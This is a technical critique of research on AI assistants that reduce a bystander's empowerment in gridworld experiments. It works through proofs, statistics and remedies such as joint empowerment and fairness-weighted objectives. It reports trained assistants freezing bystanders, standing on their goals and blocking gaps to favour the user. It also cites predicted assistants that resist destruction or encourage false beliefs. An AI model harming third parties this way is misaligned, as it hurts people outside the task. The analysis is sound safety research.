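$L$ is the loss from the extra trade-off actions, and $G$ is the bystander's net gain from every other difference between the two assistants. Each unit of excess mass adds at least $\delta_B$ to $L$, so $L \ge \eta\delta_B$. By assumption, $G \le \epsilon_{\text{out}}$. Subtracting gives $D_B \ge \eta\delta_B - \epsilon_{\text{out}}$, which is positive whenever the theorem's condition holds.

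The proof does not use the user's gain, $\delta_U$, so it would also work for an assistant that closes corridors because of a bug, or one built to harass the bystander. The theorem adds up the damage from trade-off actions, assuming the assistant chooses them. It does not explain why an assistant trained to help the user would do so.

Deleting the condition on the user's gain would make the theorem more general without losing anything. As it stands, an action that hurts the bystander without helping the user is not a trade-off action, so its harm counts only as a negative entry in $G$. Some of the harm in the first version's experiments may be of this kind, because the assistant pushed a box into the hallway and never pulled it back to let the bystander out.

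Explaining the assistant's choice would require an extra premise. One such premise is that the assistant often reaches states where every action that is best for the user harms the bystander by at least $\delta_B$. An assistant that reliably does what is best for the user would then have to harm the bystander. This premise is much stronger than Definition 4.1, under which an action can be a trade-off even when a harmless one would have helped the user just as much.

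### What the limit on offsetting gains has to cover

Yang and colleagues' proof uses the limit $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ to cover the effects of all other actions, any beneficial side effects, and the fact that the two assistants lead to different states. For instance, a random assistant might do most of its damage in a part of the grid that the trained assistant never enters. The bystander then gains from the trained assistant's absence there, and this gain also belongs in $G$.

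In practice, $G$ is the remainder $L - D_B$. The obvious way to find $G$, measuring the bystander's total empowerment under both assistants, already gives $D_B$ without the theorem.

A limit that holds for any assistant is too loose to be useful. On a five-by-five grid, the bystander's position can carry at most $\log_2 25 = 4.64$ bits. Over a 50-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, this allows gains of up to 183 bits, so the 0.8-bit loss in the example above would prove nothing. A useful limit requires knowing specifically what the trained assistant does for the bystander.

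### Counting the same loss twice

$L$, which adds up the local losses, can also count the same damage more than once. Each local loss is a difference between long-run totals, so it already includes the damage that the assistant's later actions will do.

Suppose the assistant has one chance to enter a corridor. Once inside, it can close the corridor, which makes the bystander lose 1 bit in total. The trained assistant enters and closes it, while the reference assistant does neither. For simplicity, suppose also that there is no discounting and that both steps help the user.

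Closing the corridor correctly registers a loss of 1 bit. Entering also registers a loss of 1 bit, because $Q_B$ is calculated with the trained assistant following its own policy afterwards, and that policy closes the corridor. The excess mass is 2 and the loss for each action is 1 bit, so $\eta\delta_B = 2$, although the bystander actually loses only 1 bit.

The theorem stays true if $G$ includes the correction, but the formula $D_B = L - G$ then requires an "offsetting gain" of 1 bit even though nothing has improved for the bystander. Anyone who looked for real gains would find none, set $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ to zero, and conclude that the bystander had lost at least 2 bits.

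The mistake can also reverse the answer. Suppose that before entering the corridor, the trained assistant moves a box out of the way, which is worth 1.5 bits to the bystander, and the reference assistant doesn't. The bystander is then 0.5 bits better off with the trained assistant. But the local losses still add up to 2 bits and the only real gain is 1.5 bits, so subtracting only real gains from the losses gives disempowerment of at least 0.5 bits.

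In other cases, the local losses are far too small. Suppose an open corridor is worth 0.1 bits per step to the bystander, 40 steps remain, and a closed corridor stays closed. The trained assistant closes it immediately, and if forced to wait, would close it one step later. Waiting would therefore preserve only one step of the bystander's empowerment, so the local loss from closing now is 0.1 bits. Compared with a reference assistant that never closes the corridor, the bystander loses 4 bits. The local loss is smaller when the assistant is more likely to close the corridor soon after a delay.

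The theorem is still true despite this second error, because 0.1 bits is a valid lower limit on a loss of 4 bits. But the error means that $\delta_B$ can be tiny in cases where the assistant does persistent harm.

### A standard repair

Reinforcement learning has a well-known way of adding up the effects of single actions without this problem. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it while looking for ways to improve a policy safely. They start from the *advantage* of an action under an old policy:

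$$A_{\text{old}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) - V_{\text{old}}(s)$$

Here $V_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the expected total reward from following the old policy, and $Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ once and then going back to the old policy. Their *performance-difference lemma*, without the scaling factor they put on values, is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(S_t,A_t)\Big]$$

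An action's advantage under the old policy is the reward for the current step plus the change in the future reward expected under that policy. When these advantages are added up over the states and actions the new policy produces, each expected future total appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel except the one at the start. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows equivalently that if an agent following the new policy receives the old policy's advantage as its reward at each step, its expected total reward exactly equals the difference between the two policies' expected total rewards.

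For bystanders, the old policy is the reference assistant. We can fix the problem by measuring each action's harm to them as if the reference assistant took over afterwards. In the two-step example, entering the corridor then counts as harmless, because the reference assistant would leave the corridor open.

| Action | Loss if the trained assistant continues | Loss if the reference assistant continues |
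|---|---|---|
| Enter the corridor | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Close the corridor | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sum | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The sum is also correct in more complicated cases. Suppose the reference assistant never enters the corridor but would close it a quarter of the time if it were inside. Entering then accounts for 0.25 bits of the loss because it creates that risk, and closing accounts for the remaining 0.75 bits. In the example where the trained assistant would close the corridor a step later anyway, the repaired method gives the full 4 bits, because the reference assistant would have left the corridor open for all 40 steps.

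Work on side effects uses a similar comparison. Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would happen if the agent took one action and then did nothing, and compare this with what would happen if it skipped that action too. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, this comparison penalizes the action that put it there. Comparing only the states immediately after each action would miss the damage, because the vase is still intact right after the agent puts it on the belt, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step.

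### When empowerment depends on the assistant

The lemma assumes that both policies receive the same reward for the same action in the same state, so it doesn't apply directly to Definition 3.1. A bystander's empowerment $E_B^H(s;\pi_A)$ depends on how the assistant behaves over the next few steps, so its value in the same state can differ between assistant policies.

*Advanced Policies* (Lee, 2020) deals with a similar problem, in which an agent gets a bonus for varying its actions, so its reward depends on its own policy. Comparing two policies then requires a correction for how much their action probabilities differ in each state.

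For bystanders, adding and subtracting one term gives the correction. If $A_B^{\text{ref}}$ is the advantage for the bystander, with empowerment and future behaviour both calculated for the reference assistant, then

$$D_B = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A_B^{\text{ref}}(S_t,A_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(E_B^H(S_t;\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - E_B^H(S_t;\pi_A)\big)\Big]$$

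The first sum is the harm from the situations that the assistant's actions lead to. The second is the harm from how the assistant would respond once the bystander is in them. For example, suppose an assistant waits by an open door and shuts it whenever the bystander approaches. It may never change the layout while the bystander stays away, but its harm appears in the second sum, because the bystander has less control in that state than it would if the reference assistant stood in the same place.

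The published program misses this second kind of harm because it estimates empowerment by assuming the assistant moves randomly. If the reference assistant also moves randomly, the second sum is zero for the quantity the program measures, and the lemma applies without correction.

A proof could also start from the bystander's side. The bystander's policy is fixed, so changing the assistant amounts to changing the bystander's environment. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a companion result for one policy in two environments, which breaks the difference in value into errors at each step. Applying this result to empowerment would require the same care, since the "reward" changes along with the environment.

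### Availability and choice

Despite these problems, the theorem is useful because it identifies two conditions that this kind of harm requires: trade-off actions must be available, and the assistant must choose them more often than the reference assistant does. If either condition fails, $\eta\delta_B$ doesn't establish any loss, however powerful the assistant is or however little of its objective concerns bystanders.

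The environment and the assistant's abilities largely determine which trade-off actions are available. An assistant that books three meeting rooms barely affects a colleague in an office with 30 rooms, but leaves the colleague with none in an office with three. The objective affects whether the assistant makes those bookings. Competition between people's options can also leave the assistant with no harmless way to help the user equally well. The three explanations are therefore parts of one account, although the theorem doesn't show how much each contributes. Yang and colleagues present their experiments as support for the theorem, but testing its conditions would require counting the trade-off actions and measuring the offsetting gains.

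The theorem also can't predict harm before training. In the paper's first version, Yang and colleagues hoped a formal account of disempowerment would make it possible to predict when it occurs and how severe it is. But Definition 4.1 uses the trained assistant's policy to calculate long-run empowerment, so nobody can tell which actions are trade-offs until that policy exists. The excess mass and the offsetting gains also depend on the policy.

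The repaired version does a little better because a designer who knows the reference assistant's policy can calculate in advance how much the bystander would lose from each action in each state. The total loss still depends on which states the trained assistant visits, so averaging over the reference assistant's runs can be misleading. For example, a random assistant may seldom reach a particular doorway, so the harmful actions available there hardly affect its average, even though a trained assistant may spend most of the episode there. Kakade and Langford describe this mismatch for ordinary rewards.

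The designer could also find a worst case by training an assistant to minimise the bystander's empowerment. If even that assistant did little damage, the environment would be fairly safe for this bystander. If it did a lot, that would be weak evidence about an assistant trained to help someone else. In a small gridworld, it is easier to train the real assistant and measure the result. This takes Yang and colleagues about three minutes per layout and objective on one graphics card.

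## Testing capability against objective in 400 layouts

Training in a small gridworld takes little compute, so Yang and colleagues could test many more layouts than the four they had drawn by hand. For the main experiment of the revised version, a program generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In every layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to get the user to its goal. Each training run lasted 1.25 million simulated steps (250 epochs of 100 episodes, with 50 steps per episode).

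The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander's effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box (non-embodied) | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

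Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, that its rate depends strongly on the objective, and that more capable assistants do not always do more harm. The claim about the objective has the best support, nearly all of it from the two non-embodied assistants.

The rate was higher with goal inference for all four kinds of assistant. This is surprising because, if an assistant does harm by piling up options that the user doesn't need, rewarding it only for the user's goals should make it less harmful.

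### How the assistants did harm

Each kind of assistant behaved differently in its worst layout. The push-only assistant stood on the bystander's goal, and the one that could also pull boxes guarded a narrow gap in some runs. The non-embodied assistant left a trapped bystander where it was, and the one that could freeze the bystander did so. The bystander lost more bits from some of these behaviours than from others.

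An assistant standing on a goal blocks only one cell, which is a small loss in bits, so the damage probably comes from what the bystander does next. The bystander's planner has no other destination, so the bystander keeps trying to reach the goal, and the program measures its empowerment there at every step. If boxes and walls surround that spot, the bystander's total stays low for the rest of the episode. On open floor, the bystander would still score no points, but its measured empowerment would hardly change.

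Trapped bystanders should be rare, because the layout generator keeps boxes off the bystander's shortest path to its first goal and rejects any layout where that goal becomes unreachable. A bystander can therefore start behind a closed barrier only if its first goal is behind it too. The bystander would collect one point, and then the goal could reappear outside the barrier.

Freezing is the most damaging action because nothing a frozen bystander tries has any effect. A bystander frozen for half of an episode loses about half of its total empowerment, wherever the boxes are.

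The researchers chose these examples because they had the worst outcomes. Even if all the layouts were equally harmful and their results differed only through chance in training and measurement, the highest of 100 would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The researchers looked at five runs in each of these layouts, and a behaviour that recurs is unlikely to be a fluke. But nobody counted how often each behaviour occurs in the other 99 layouts, so the push-only assistant's 43%, for instance, may have little to do with standing on goals.

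### Why goal inference might lead to freezing

Giving the non-embodied assistant the ability to freeze people raised the rate from 58% to 96% under goal inference, but lowered it from 31% to 27% under empowerment maximisation.

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that an assistant rewarded for the user's goals gains by keeping the bystander out of the user's way, and that one trained on empowerment gains less from this because its estimates already assume random movement.

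A small example suggests a different reason for the same pattern. Suppose the user wants to move east into an empty cell, and the bystander stands just east of that cell. The bystander picks one of four moves at random, and if both try to enter the cell, neither moves, so the user's move fails a quarter of the time. Freezing the bystander raises the user's chance of success from 75% to 100%, which gives an assistant rewarded for the user's goals a reason to do it.

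Freezing the bystander doesn't change the user's empowerment over one step. The user stands still only when it has tried to go east, and empowerment counts that failed move as a distinct outcome. Each of its four moves therefore has a different outcome, which gives it 2 bits whether or not the bystander is frozen. Over three steps, the bystander's random moves would make the outcomes slightly less predictable, so freezing it could increase the user's empowerment, but probably not by much.

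The two explanations predict different results if the assistant's estimates use the bystander's real planner instead of random moves. If the assumption of random movement discourages freezing, an empowerment-trained assistant should start freezing the bystander. In the example, the user would still have 2 bits if the bystander always went for the same cell, so the assistant would still have no reason to freeze the bystander.

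Neither explanation fits the first version of the study very well. In that version, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander in a hand-made layout. It did so more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose at the same time. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the freeze in the first version lasted four steps instead of three, and the user and bystander followed learned policies instead of planners. But maximising empowerment doesn't guarantee that the assistant won't freeze the bystander. The 27% could include some layouts where the assistant froze the bystander constantly. Counting the freezes in each episode would show whether it includes any.

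### Which differences could be chance

Yang and colleagues compare the objectives with a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts are from what one would expect if both objectives had the same underlying rate. For the assistant that can freeze people, the two objectives together produced 123 disempowering layouts, so equal rates would mean 61.5 each. The actual counts were 27 and 96. The statistic is

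$$\chi^2 = \frac{(27-61.5)^2}{61.5} + \frac{(96-61.5)^2}{61.5} + \frac{(73-38.5)^2}{38.5} + \frac{(4-38.5)^2}{38.5} = 100.5$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and practically never produces a value of 100. The same calculation gives 14.8 for the non-embodied assistant without freezing ($p \approx 0.0001$), 0.51 for pushing and pulling ($p \approx 0.47$) and 0.72 for pushing only ($p \approx 0.39$). The objective therefore made a clear difference for the non-embodied assistants, while the gaps of five and six points for the embodied ones could easily be due to chance.

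However, this test wrongly assumes that the two sets of results are independent. Both objectives were tested on the same 100 layouts, and some layouts are probably dangerous for the bystander under either objective. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with exam scores. A ten-point difference between two students means more if they sat the same exam, because one year's exam may just be easier than another's.

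The usual test for paired yes-or-no results, McNemar's test, ignores the layouts where both objectives gave the same answer. Let $b$ be the number of layouts where only goal inference disempowered the bystander, and $c$ the number where only empowerment maximisation did. The statistic is then

$$\chi^2_{\text{paired}} = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The published rates determine $b-c$, but they only limit $b+c$ to a range for each kind of assistant. With freezing, for example, at least 23 of the 100 layouts must have been disempowering under both objectives, because 27 and 96 add up to 123.

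| What the assistant can do | Chi-square if independent | Possible range if paired |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 0.72 | 0.39 to 6 |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 0.51 | 0.30 to 5 |
| Move any box | 14.8 | 8.2 to 27 |
| Move any box and freeze | 100.5 | 62 to 69 |

The results for the non-embodied assistants hold up however the layouts overlap, but the results for the embodied ones remain open. If goal inference disempowered the bystander in exactly the layouts where empowerment maximisation did, plus six more, the push-only difference would be just significant ($p \approx 0.03$ on an exact test). The number of layouts with each combination of outcomes would be enough to decide, and the researchers must already have it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, describes the precision gained from paired comparisons as "free" and recommends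 reporting paired differences and the correlation between scores whenever two systems face the same questions.

More training runs per layout would also help. Wang distinguishes between noise due to the choice of questions and noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time, and notes that training seeds can add to the second kind. For assistants, the first kind comes from which layouts the program generated, and the second from how a particular training run turned out. The inconsistent gap in the push-and-pull layout suggests that training runs vary a lot. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that two typical models must differ by 11 points to count as significantly different in an unpaired test, but by only two to four points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Pairing and averaging might also make the gaps for the embodied assistants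 detectable. Five runs in one layout should still count as one layout, because runs that share walls and boxes are not independent evidence about other layouts.

### What an ineffective assistant would score

An assistant with no effect would "disempower" the bystander in roughly 50% of layouts, which is the baseline for judging whether 43% is a lot. Definition 3.1 counts any loss, however small. If one random assistant were compared with another, the estimates would still differ slightly by chance, and the bystander would come out worse about half of the time.

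In 100 layouts, a true rate of 50% produces a result between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. Four of the eight published rates (43%, 49%, 56% and 58%) fall inside this range. The 61% lies just outside, which is not very surprising among eight results. Only the 96% suggests widespread harm. The 31% and 27% are well below what an ineffective assistant would score. If any positive difference counted as disempowerment, the bystander was at least as well off with the non-embodied, empowerment-trained assistant as with the random one in about seven out of ten layouts.

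The range of 27% to 96% is therefore poor evidence that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, but it also doesn't show that most of the assistants were harmless. A rate of 43% could mean that little changed in any layout, or that 43% of bystanders lost nearly everything and the rest gained a little. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the size of each loss and how much it varied between runs.

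Two of the rates may be so low because of how the random assistant behaves. The generator keeps boxes off the bystander's first route, so moving boxes at random will put one in the way more often than it clears one. A random non-embodied assistant can move a box at almost every step, wherever the box is. A trained assistant that frees the user and then leaves the other boxes alone would look good by comparison, even if it ignored the bystander.

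The problem is worse when the random assistant can freeze people. Suppose one of its 18 possible actions is a three-step freeze, and a second freeze has no effect until the first one ends. It then freezes the bystander after 18 steps on average, so the bystander can't move for about three steps in every 21, or a seventh of the episode. If the bystander would have had 100 bits over an episode without interference, it has about 86 with this assistant. A trained assistant that never freezes anyone but reduces the bystander's total by ten bits by blocking a route would leave it with 90, which is an improvement under Definition 3.1.

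The 27% could therefore leave out a good deal of harm. The same baseline makes the 96% more convincing, because the goal-trained assistant had to do more damage than one that already froze the bystander sometimes.

### Two changes at once

Yang and colleagues call the goal-directed objective "goal inference", although the assistant trained on it does not need to infer the goal. Its reward depends on the user reaching the goal, and its observations include the goal's location. The empowerment-trained assistant observes neither person's goal, so the two assistants differ in the information they receive as well as in their objectives.

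This matters most for freezing. An assistant that knows where the user is going can freeze the bystander just before it gets in the way. An assistant without that information would have to guess from the user's movements. Some of the 69-point gap might therefore come from the extra information. The objective is the more likely cause of most of the gap, because the empowerment score gives no direct credit for getting the user to a goal, whatever the assistant knows.

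The 96% rate is for an assistant that is always right about its user's goal. An assistant that had to infer the goal could do other kinds of harm. In Du and colleagues' gridworld, assistants with the wrong list of candidate goals put a block on the real goal. With a bystander present, a wrong guess could lead an assistant to clear a path that nobody needs and leave the boxes in somebody else's way.

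Each kind of assistant had its own 100 layouts, so comparisons between kinds are less precise, but they are still fair if the generator used the same settings for all four.

The four kinds don't form a single scale of capability either. An assistant gains an ability when pulling is added to pushing, or freezing to moving any box, but going from an embodied assistant to a non-embodied one replaces one ability with another. The non-embodied assistant can reach every box, but it can't stand on a goal or guard a gap, as the embodied assistants did in the worst layouts. With empowerment maximisation, the only large fall in the rate, from 56% to 31%, comes with this change. The further fall to 27% is well within chance. This is weak support for the claim that a more capable assistant can do less harm, because the assistant that did less harm had also lost a way of doing harm.

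The generator boxes the user in at the start of every layout, so the rates also can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would harm bystanders in grids where the user starts free.

### The three explanations after the experiment

The results are consistent with a weaker form of the control explanation, in which control gives an assistant the means to do harm but something else determines whether it uses them. Adding the ability to pull raised the rate by 13 points with empowerment maximisation and 12 with goal inference, though neither increase is quite significant ($p \approx 0.07$ and $0.09$). Adding the ability to freeze raised the rate with goal inference by 38 points, far too much to be chance. Without that ability, the rate was close to what an ineffective assistant would score. Freezing had no measurable effect on the rate with empowerment maximisation. This pattern fits the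 theorem on trade-off actions, which requires harmful actions to be both available and chosen.

The evidence that the objective matters is stronger. Changing it in identical layouts changed the outcome by 27 points without freezing and by 69 points with it. But the results contradict the expected account of why it matters, which predicts that an assistant rewarded for what the user wants will be less harmful. In the meeting-room example, an assistant rewarded for meetings held had no reason to book spare rooms. But if the colleague sometimes took a room just before the manager wanted it, the assistant would have a reason to lock the colleague out of the booking page if it could. The gridworld assistant was in that position. It could easily remove a person as an obstacle, and its score didn't include the harm to that person.

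The experiment provides the least evidence on whether people's options compete. If the goal-trained assistant freezes the bystander because the bystander keeps getting in the user's way, then the two compete for space and the assistant favours the user. But the low rates with empowerment maximisation suggest that helping the user does not always harm the bystander. If these assistants improved the user's position in most layouts, many bystanders lost nothing relative to a random assistant. Confirming this would require measuring the user's gain and the bystander's loss in each layout, because a percentage of layouts can't show whether the two rise together.

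### Runs that would separate the explanations

Most of these problems have straightforward remedies, since the environment already lets a designer vary the assistant's abilities, objective and layout separately.

| Change to the experiment | What the result would tell |
|---|---|
| Use the same layouts for all four kinds of assistant | Whether an added ability makes a given layout more harmful |
| Let the empowerment-trained assistant see the user's goal, and hide it from the goal-trained one | How much of the gap comes from information |
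| Compare with an inactive assistant, and with a random one that never freezes | Whether the low rates reflect a harmful baseline |
| Compare one random assistant with another | The rate that chance alone produces |
| Start some users in the open | Whether the harm depends on having to rescue the user |
| Let the user and the bystander pass through each other | Whether the assistant freezes people to stop them from getting in the way |

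Letting people pass through each other is the best test of competition for space. Harris and Suo made the same change in their maze. In Disempower-Grid, this change would remove only the bystander's power to obstruct the user, leaving the boxes, the objective and the assistant's abilities as they are. If the goal-trained assistant then stopped freezing the bystander, competition for space would be the reason it had done so before. If it continued, there would have to be another cause, such as a habit from early in training that never reduced its reward.

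This would need little computing power. Four sets of abilities, two objectives and two levels of information make 16 assistants. Training each assistant five times in each of 100 shared layouts takes 8,000 runs. At three minutes per run, a single graphics card like the one Yang and colleagues used would finish in about 17 days.

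## What protecting the bystander costs the user

The simplest way to protect a bystander is to add the bystander's options to the assistant's score. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, the first version of the bystander study, tried this with *joint empowerment*, the sum of the two people's effective empowerment:

$$R_A(s) = E_U(s) + E_B(s)$$

Van der Heiden and colleagues proposed the sum in 2020 to help agents coordinate on shared tasks. Yang and colleagues expected it to fall short, especially when the two people had different goals, but it protected the bystander better than they predicted.

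### Adding the bystander's empowerment

The test used the 106 variations of the push-and-pull layout in which the plain objective had disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander had significantly more empowerment and reward than with the plain one, and the user had significantly less reward. In the original layout, the user lost only part of the assistant's help, since both people still had more empowerment and reward than with a random assistant.

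The paper's main text and the appendix to its first version disagree on how often the bystander gained. The main text gives 52% of layouts, with no significant effect in the other 48%. The appendix counts 51 layouts in which the bystander's empowerment rose and 55 in which it did not, or 48% and 52%. Someone may have swapped the two figures, and the revised version repeats the 52%. The discrepancy barely changes the average result. The bystander's empowerment was 2.08% above the level with a random assistant in the first group and 0.59% below it in the second, so joint empowerment mostly prevented a loss, with an average gain of only 0.7% by the appendix's count or 0.8% by the main text's.

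The significance test for the first group is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Yang and colleagues sorted the layouts by whether the bystander's empowerment had risen and then found a significant rise in the layouts where it had. The comparison between the two objectives across all 106 layouts is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this sorting.

The user's loss is surprising. If leaving the hallway open would have helped the user just as much, as Yang and colleagues say of the original layout, an assistant trained on the joint objective could have protected the bystander without making the user worse off. One possible reason it didn't is that the hallway fits only one person at a time, so a bystander who can use it sometimes gets in the user's way. The other is that the joint objective is harder to learn, and the assistant learned a mediocre policy. Longer training would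 reduce the user's loss only in the second case.

With equal weights, the user may also give up more than is needed to protect the bystander. In the office with three meeting rooms, one room is worth 1 bit to a person, two are worth 1.58 and three are worth 2. Suppose the assistant's score is the manager's bits plus $w$ times the colleague's.

| Weight on the colleague | Manager's rooms | Colleague's rooms |
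|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.42 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 to 2.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 2.4 | 0 | 3 |

At a weight of 1, which is joint empowerment, the second and third rows score the same, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the split that favours its user. With a weight of 0.9, the colleague would get a room and the manager would still have two. Yang and colleagues tested only the equal sum, so it is unclear how much of the user's loss in the gridworld a smaller weight would have avoided.

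### An objective that favours people with few options

A sum of bits also ignores how people share them. Two people with 3 bits each score the same as one with 5 and one with 1. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that prefers the even split. It starts from each person's goal-attainment power, $I_h$, and combines these values as

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the objective favours people with little power. At $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits of power each contribute $\tfrac{1}{8}$ to the sum, so the score is $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 2$. If one person has 5 bits and the other has 1, they contribute $\tfrac{1}{32}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the score is about 0.91. Nearly all of the second sum comes from the weaker person, so helping that person is almost the only way to improve the score.

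Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. The score must depend only on individual people's power, treat everyone alike, and rise whenever anyone gains power. People whose power is the same in two situations must not affect how those situations rank, and adding an all-powerful person must not change the score. Under these conditions, the score must be a function of a sum with one term per person. Another axiom requires that slowing everyone's progress equally not change any ranking. This leaves three families of possible terms, which grow exponentially with a person's bits, grow linearly with them, or level off.

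Aversion to inequality then rules out the linear family, leaving only the family that levels off. The axiom is the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, which requires the score to improve when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, provided the stronger person remains at least as strong as the weaker one. The linear family, which is joint empowerment's plain sum, fails because such a transfer leaves the total unchanged. The family that levels off also satisfies an alternative axiom, which requires that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

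The 2026 paper allows any $\xi$ above zero, but a small value gives weak protection. Heitzig and Potham prove that if

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

then no gains to $k$ other people, each starting with 1 bit, can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to zero. This protects a person's last choice between two certain outcomes. At $\xi = 1$ it holds against one other person, at 2 against three, and at 10 against 1,023. At 0.5 it doesn't hold even against one, since raising the other person above about 2.5 bits would be enough. In an earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, required a value of at least 1 for this reason and used 1 itself. With two other people, though, even that is too low, because raising both of them above 2 bits would justify taking away the third person's last choice.

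The formula can also work against a bystander. Suppose an assistant in a care recipient's home can raise the recipient from 1 bit of empowerment to 2 by rearranging the house, but this reduces a family caregiver from 5 bits to 3. The plain sum falls from 6 to 5, so an assistant trained on joint empowerment would leave the house alone. At $\xi = 1$, the fair score rises from 0.91 to 1.42, so an assistant trained on that score would rearrange it. This may well be the right decision, even though the caregiver loses empowerment.

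Heitzig and Potham predict that an assistant pursuing long-term power of this kind would divide resources evenly unless power grew very steeply with resources. It would usually follow social norms, because people reach their goals more easily when they can anticipate each other. It would be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. They also predict that the assistant might encourage false beliefs about other people where accurate ones would lead everyone to a bad outcome.

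These predictions about several people are informal. All four of the paper's formal results on behaviour involve a single human: the assistant limits the number of options it offers, asks for confirmation, commits itself in advance, and in most cases lets the person pause it but not destroy it. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper. The 2025 paper trained a robot in a gridworld with one human behind a locked door, and in all five runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Inequality can't arise with only one human, so neither paper tests the part of the formula that would protect a bystander.

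### Weighing other people's rewards

A designer can also count what bystanders get instead of what they could do. In the basic set-up of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent completes its own task, and then others act in the world it leaves behind. On its final step, the agent's reward is

$$r' = \alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward for that step and $s'$ is the state where it finishes. Each $V$ is one possibility for how well others will do from there, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The researchers call $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ *caring coefficients*. For an assistant, $r_1$ would be the user's reward, so $\alpha_2$ would set how much the user gives up for other people. Another variant rewards the agent for finishing in a state where others can still use their skills, which is closer to protecting their options.

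The idea was tested in a gridworld workshop, where two agents each need the only key to build a box. In one experiment, both agents worked at the same time, and the second followed a fixed routine. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the first agent learned one of three policies, depending on how much weight it gave the second.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
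|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave almost no weight to the second agent's score, it left with the key, and the second could never finish. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it at any weight above 1/90. At weights above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which moved 8 points from the first agent to the second.

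This is encouraging, because people who disagree about how much a bystander should count could still agree on returning the key. In the meeting rooms, too, every weight from 0.42 to 1 gives the same outcome. The exact weight matters when protecting the bystander makes the user much worse off. The joint empowerment results suggest that it sometimes does, although they don't show whether the bystander could have been protected with less harm to the user.

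Giving other agents too much weight can be wasteful or harmful. In one example, where two agents took turns, the first put a high weight on the second and carried extra wood to the factory for it, losing 12 points, although the second could have fetched the wood for the same loss or less. In another, an agent's shortest route crossed somebody's garden. With a weight of zero on the owner, the agent walked through, and with a weight of 1 it went round. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer route too. The agent gave the third agent the same weight as itself, but gave the owner ten times as much.

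The researchers also varied how the agent combines other people's prospects. In one example, several others enter a room from different places, and each wants to play with a doll that the agent can move. An agent that maximises the average puts the doll near most of the others. One that considers the worst case puts it where it minimises the longest walk. A third version counts each person's prospects at the end or at the start, whichever are lower, $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, so it earns nothing for making anyone better off. It doesn't move the doll, because doing so would harm one of the others.

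The third version suits an assistant that should serve its user without harming others, since it gives the assistant no reason to do tasks for bystanders. But because it adds up the results, a large enough gain for the user can outweigh a bystander's loss. It can also count restoring something for one person as compensation for harm to another.

### Taking powers away from the assistant

The remedies discussed so far change what the assistant pursues. A designer could instead limit what it can do, for example by letting it push boxes but not pull them. Yang and colleagues report that, in the first version's hand-made layouts, the push-only assistant helped its user less than one that could also pull, while the bystander lost about as much with either assistant. They suggest that restrictions may prevent harm only by keeping the assistant from helping.

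That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, since the two assistants worked in different layouts and pulling is what lets an assistant undo its own mistakes. The ability to freeze the bystander is a better candidate for removal. Without it, the rate of disempowerment under goal inference was 58% instead of 96%. Calculating how much reward the user loses to this protection would require the user's reward with and without freezing.

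A restriction is unlikely to hinder the user much if the power it removes is mainly useful for obstructing other people. An assistant seldom needs to lock a colleague out of the booking page to arrange a meeting, but it can't do its job without booking rooms. If a power is useful for both obstruction and the task, a cap may work better than a ban. If the office lets each assistant hold at most two of the three rooms, the manager has 1.58 bits and the colleague has 1, the same as with a weight between 0.42 and 1.

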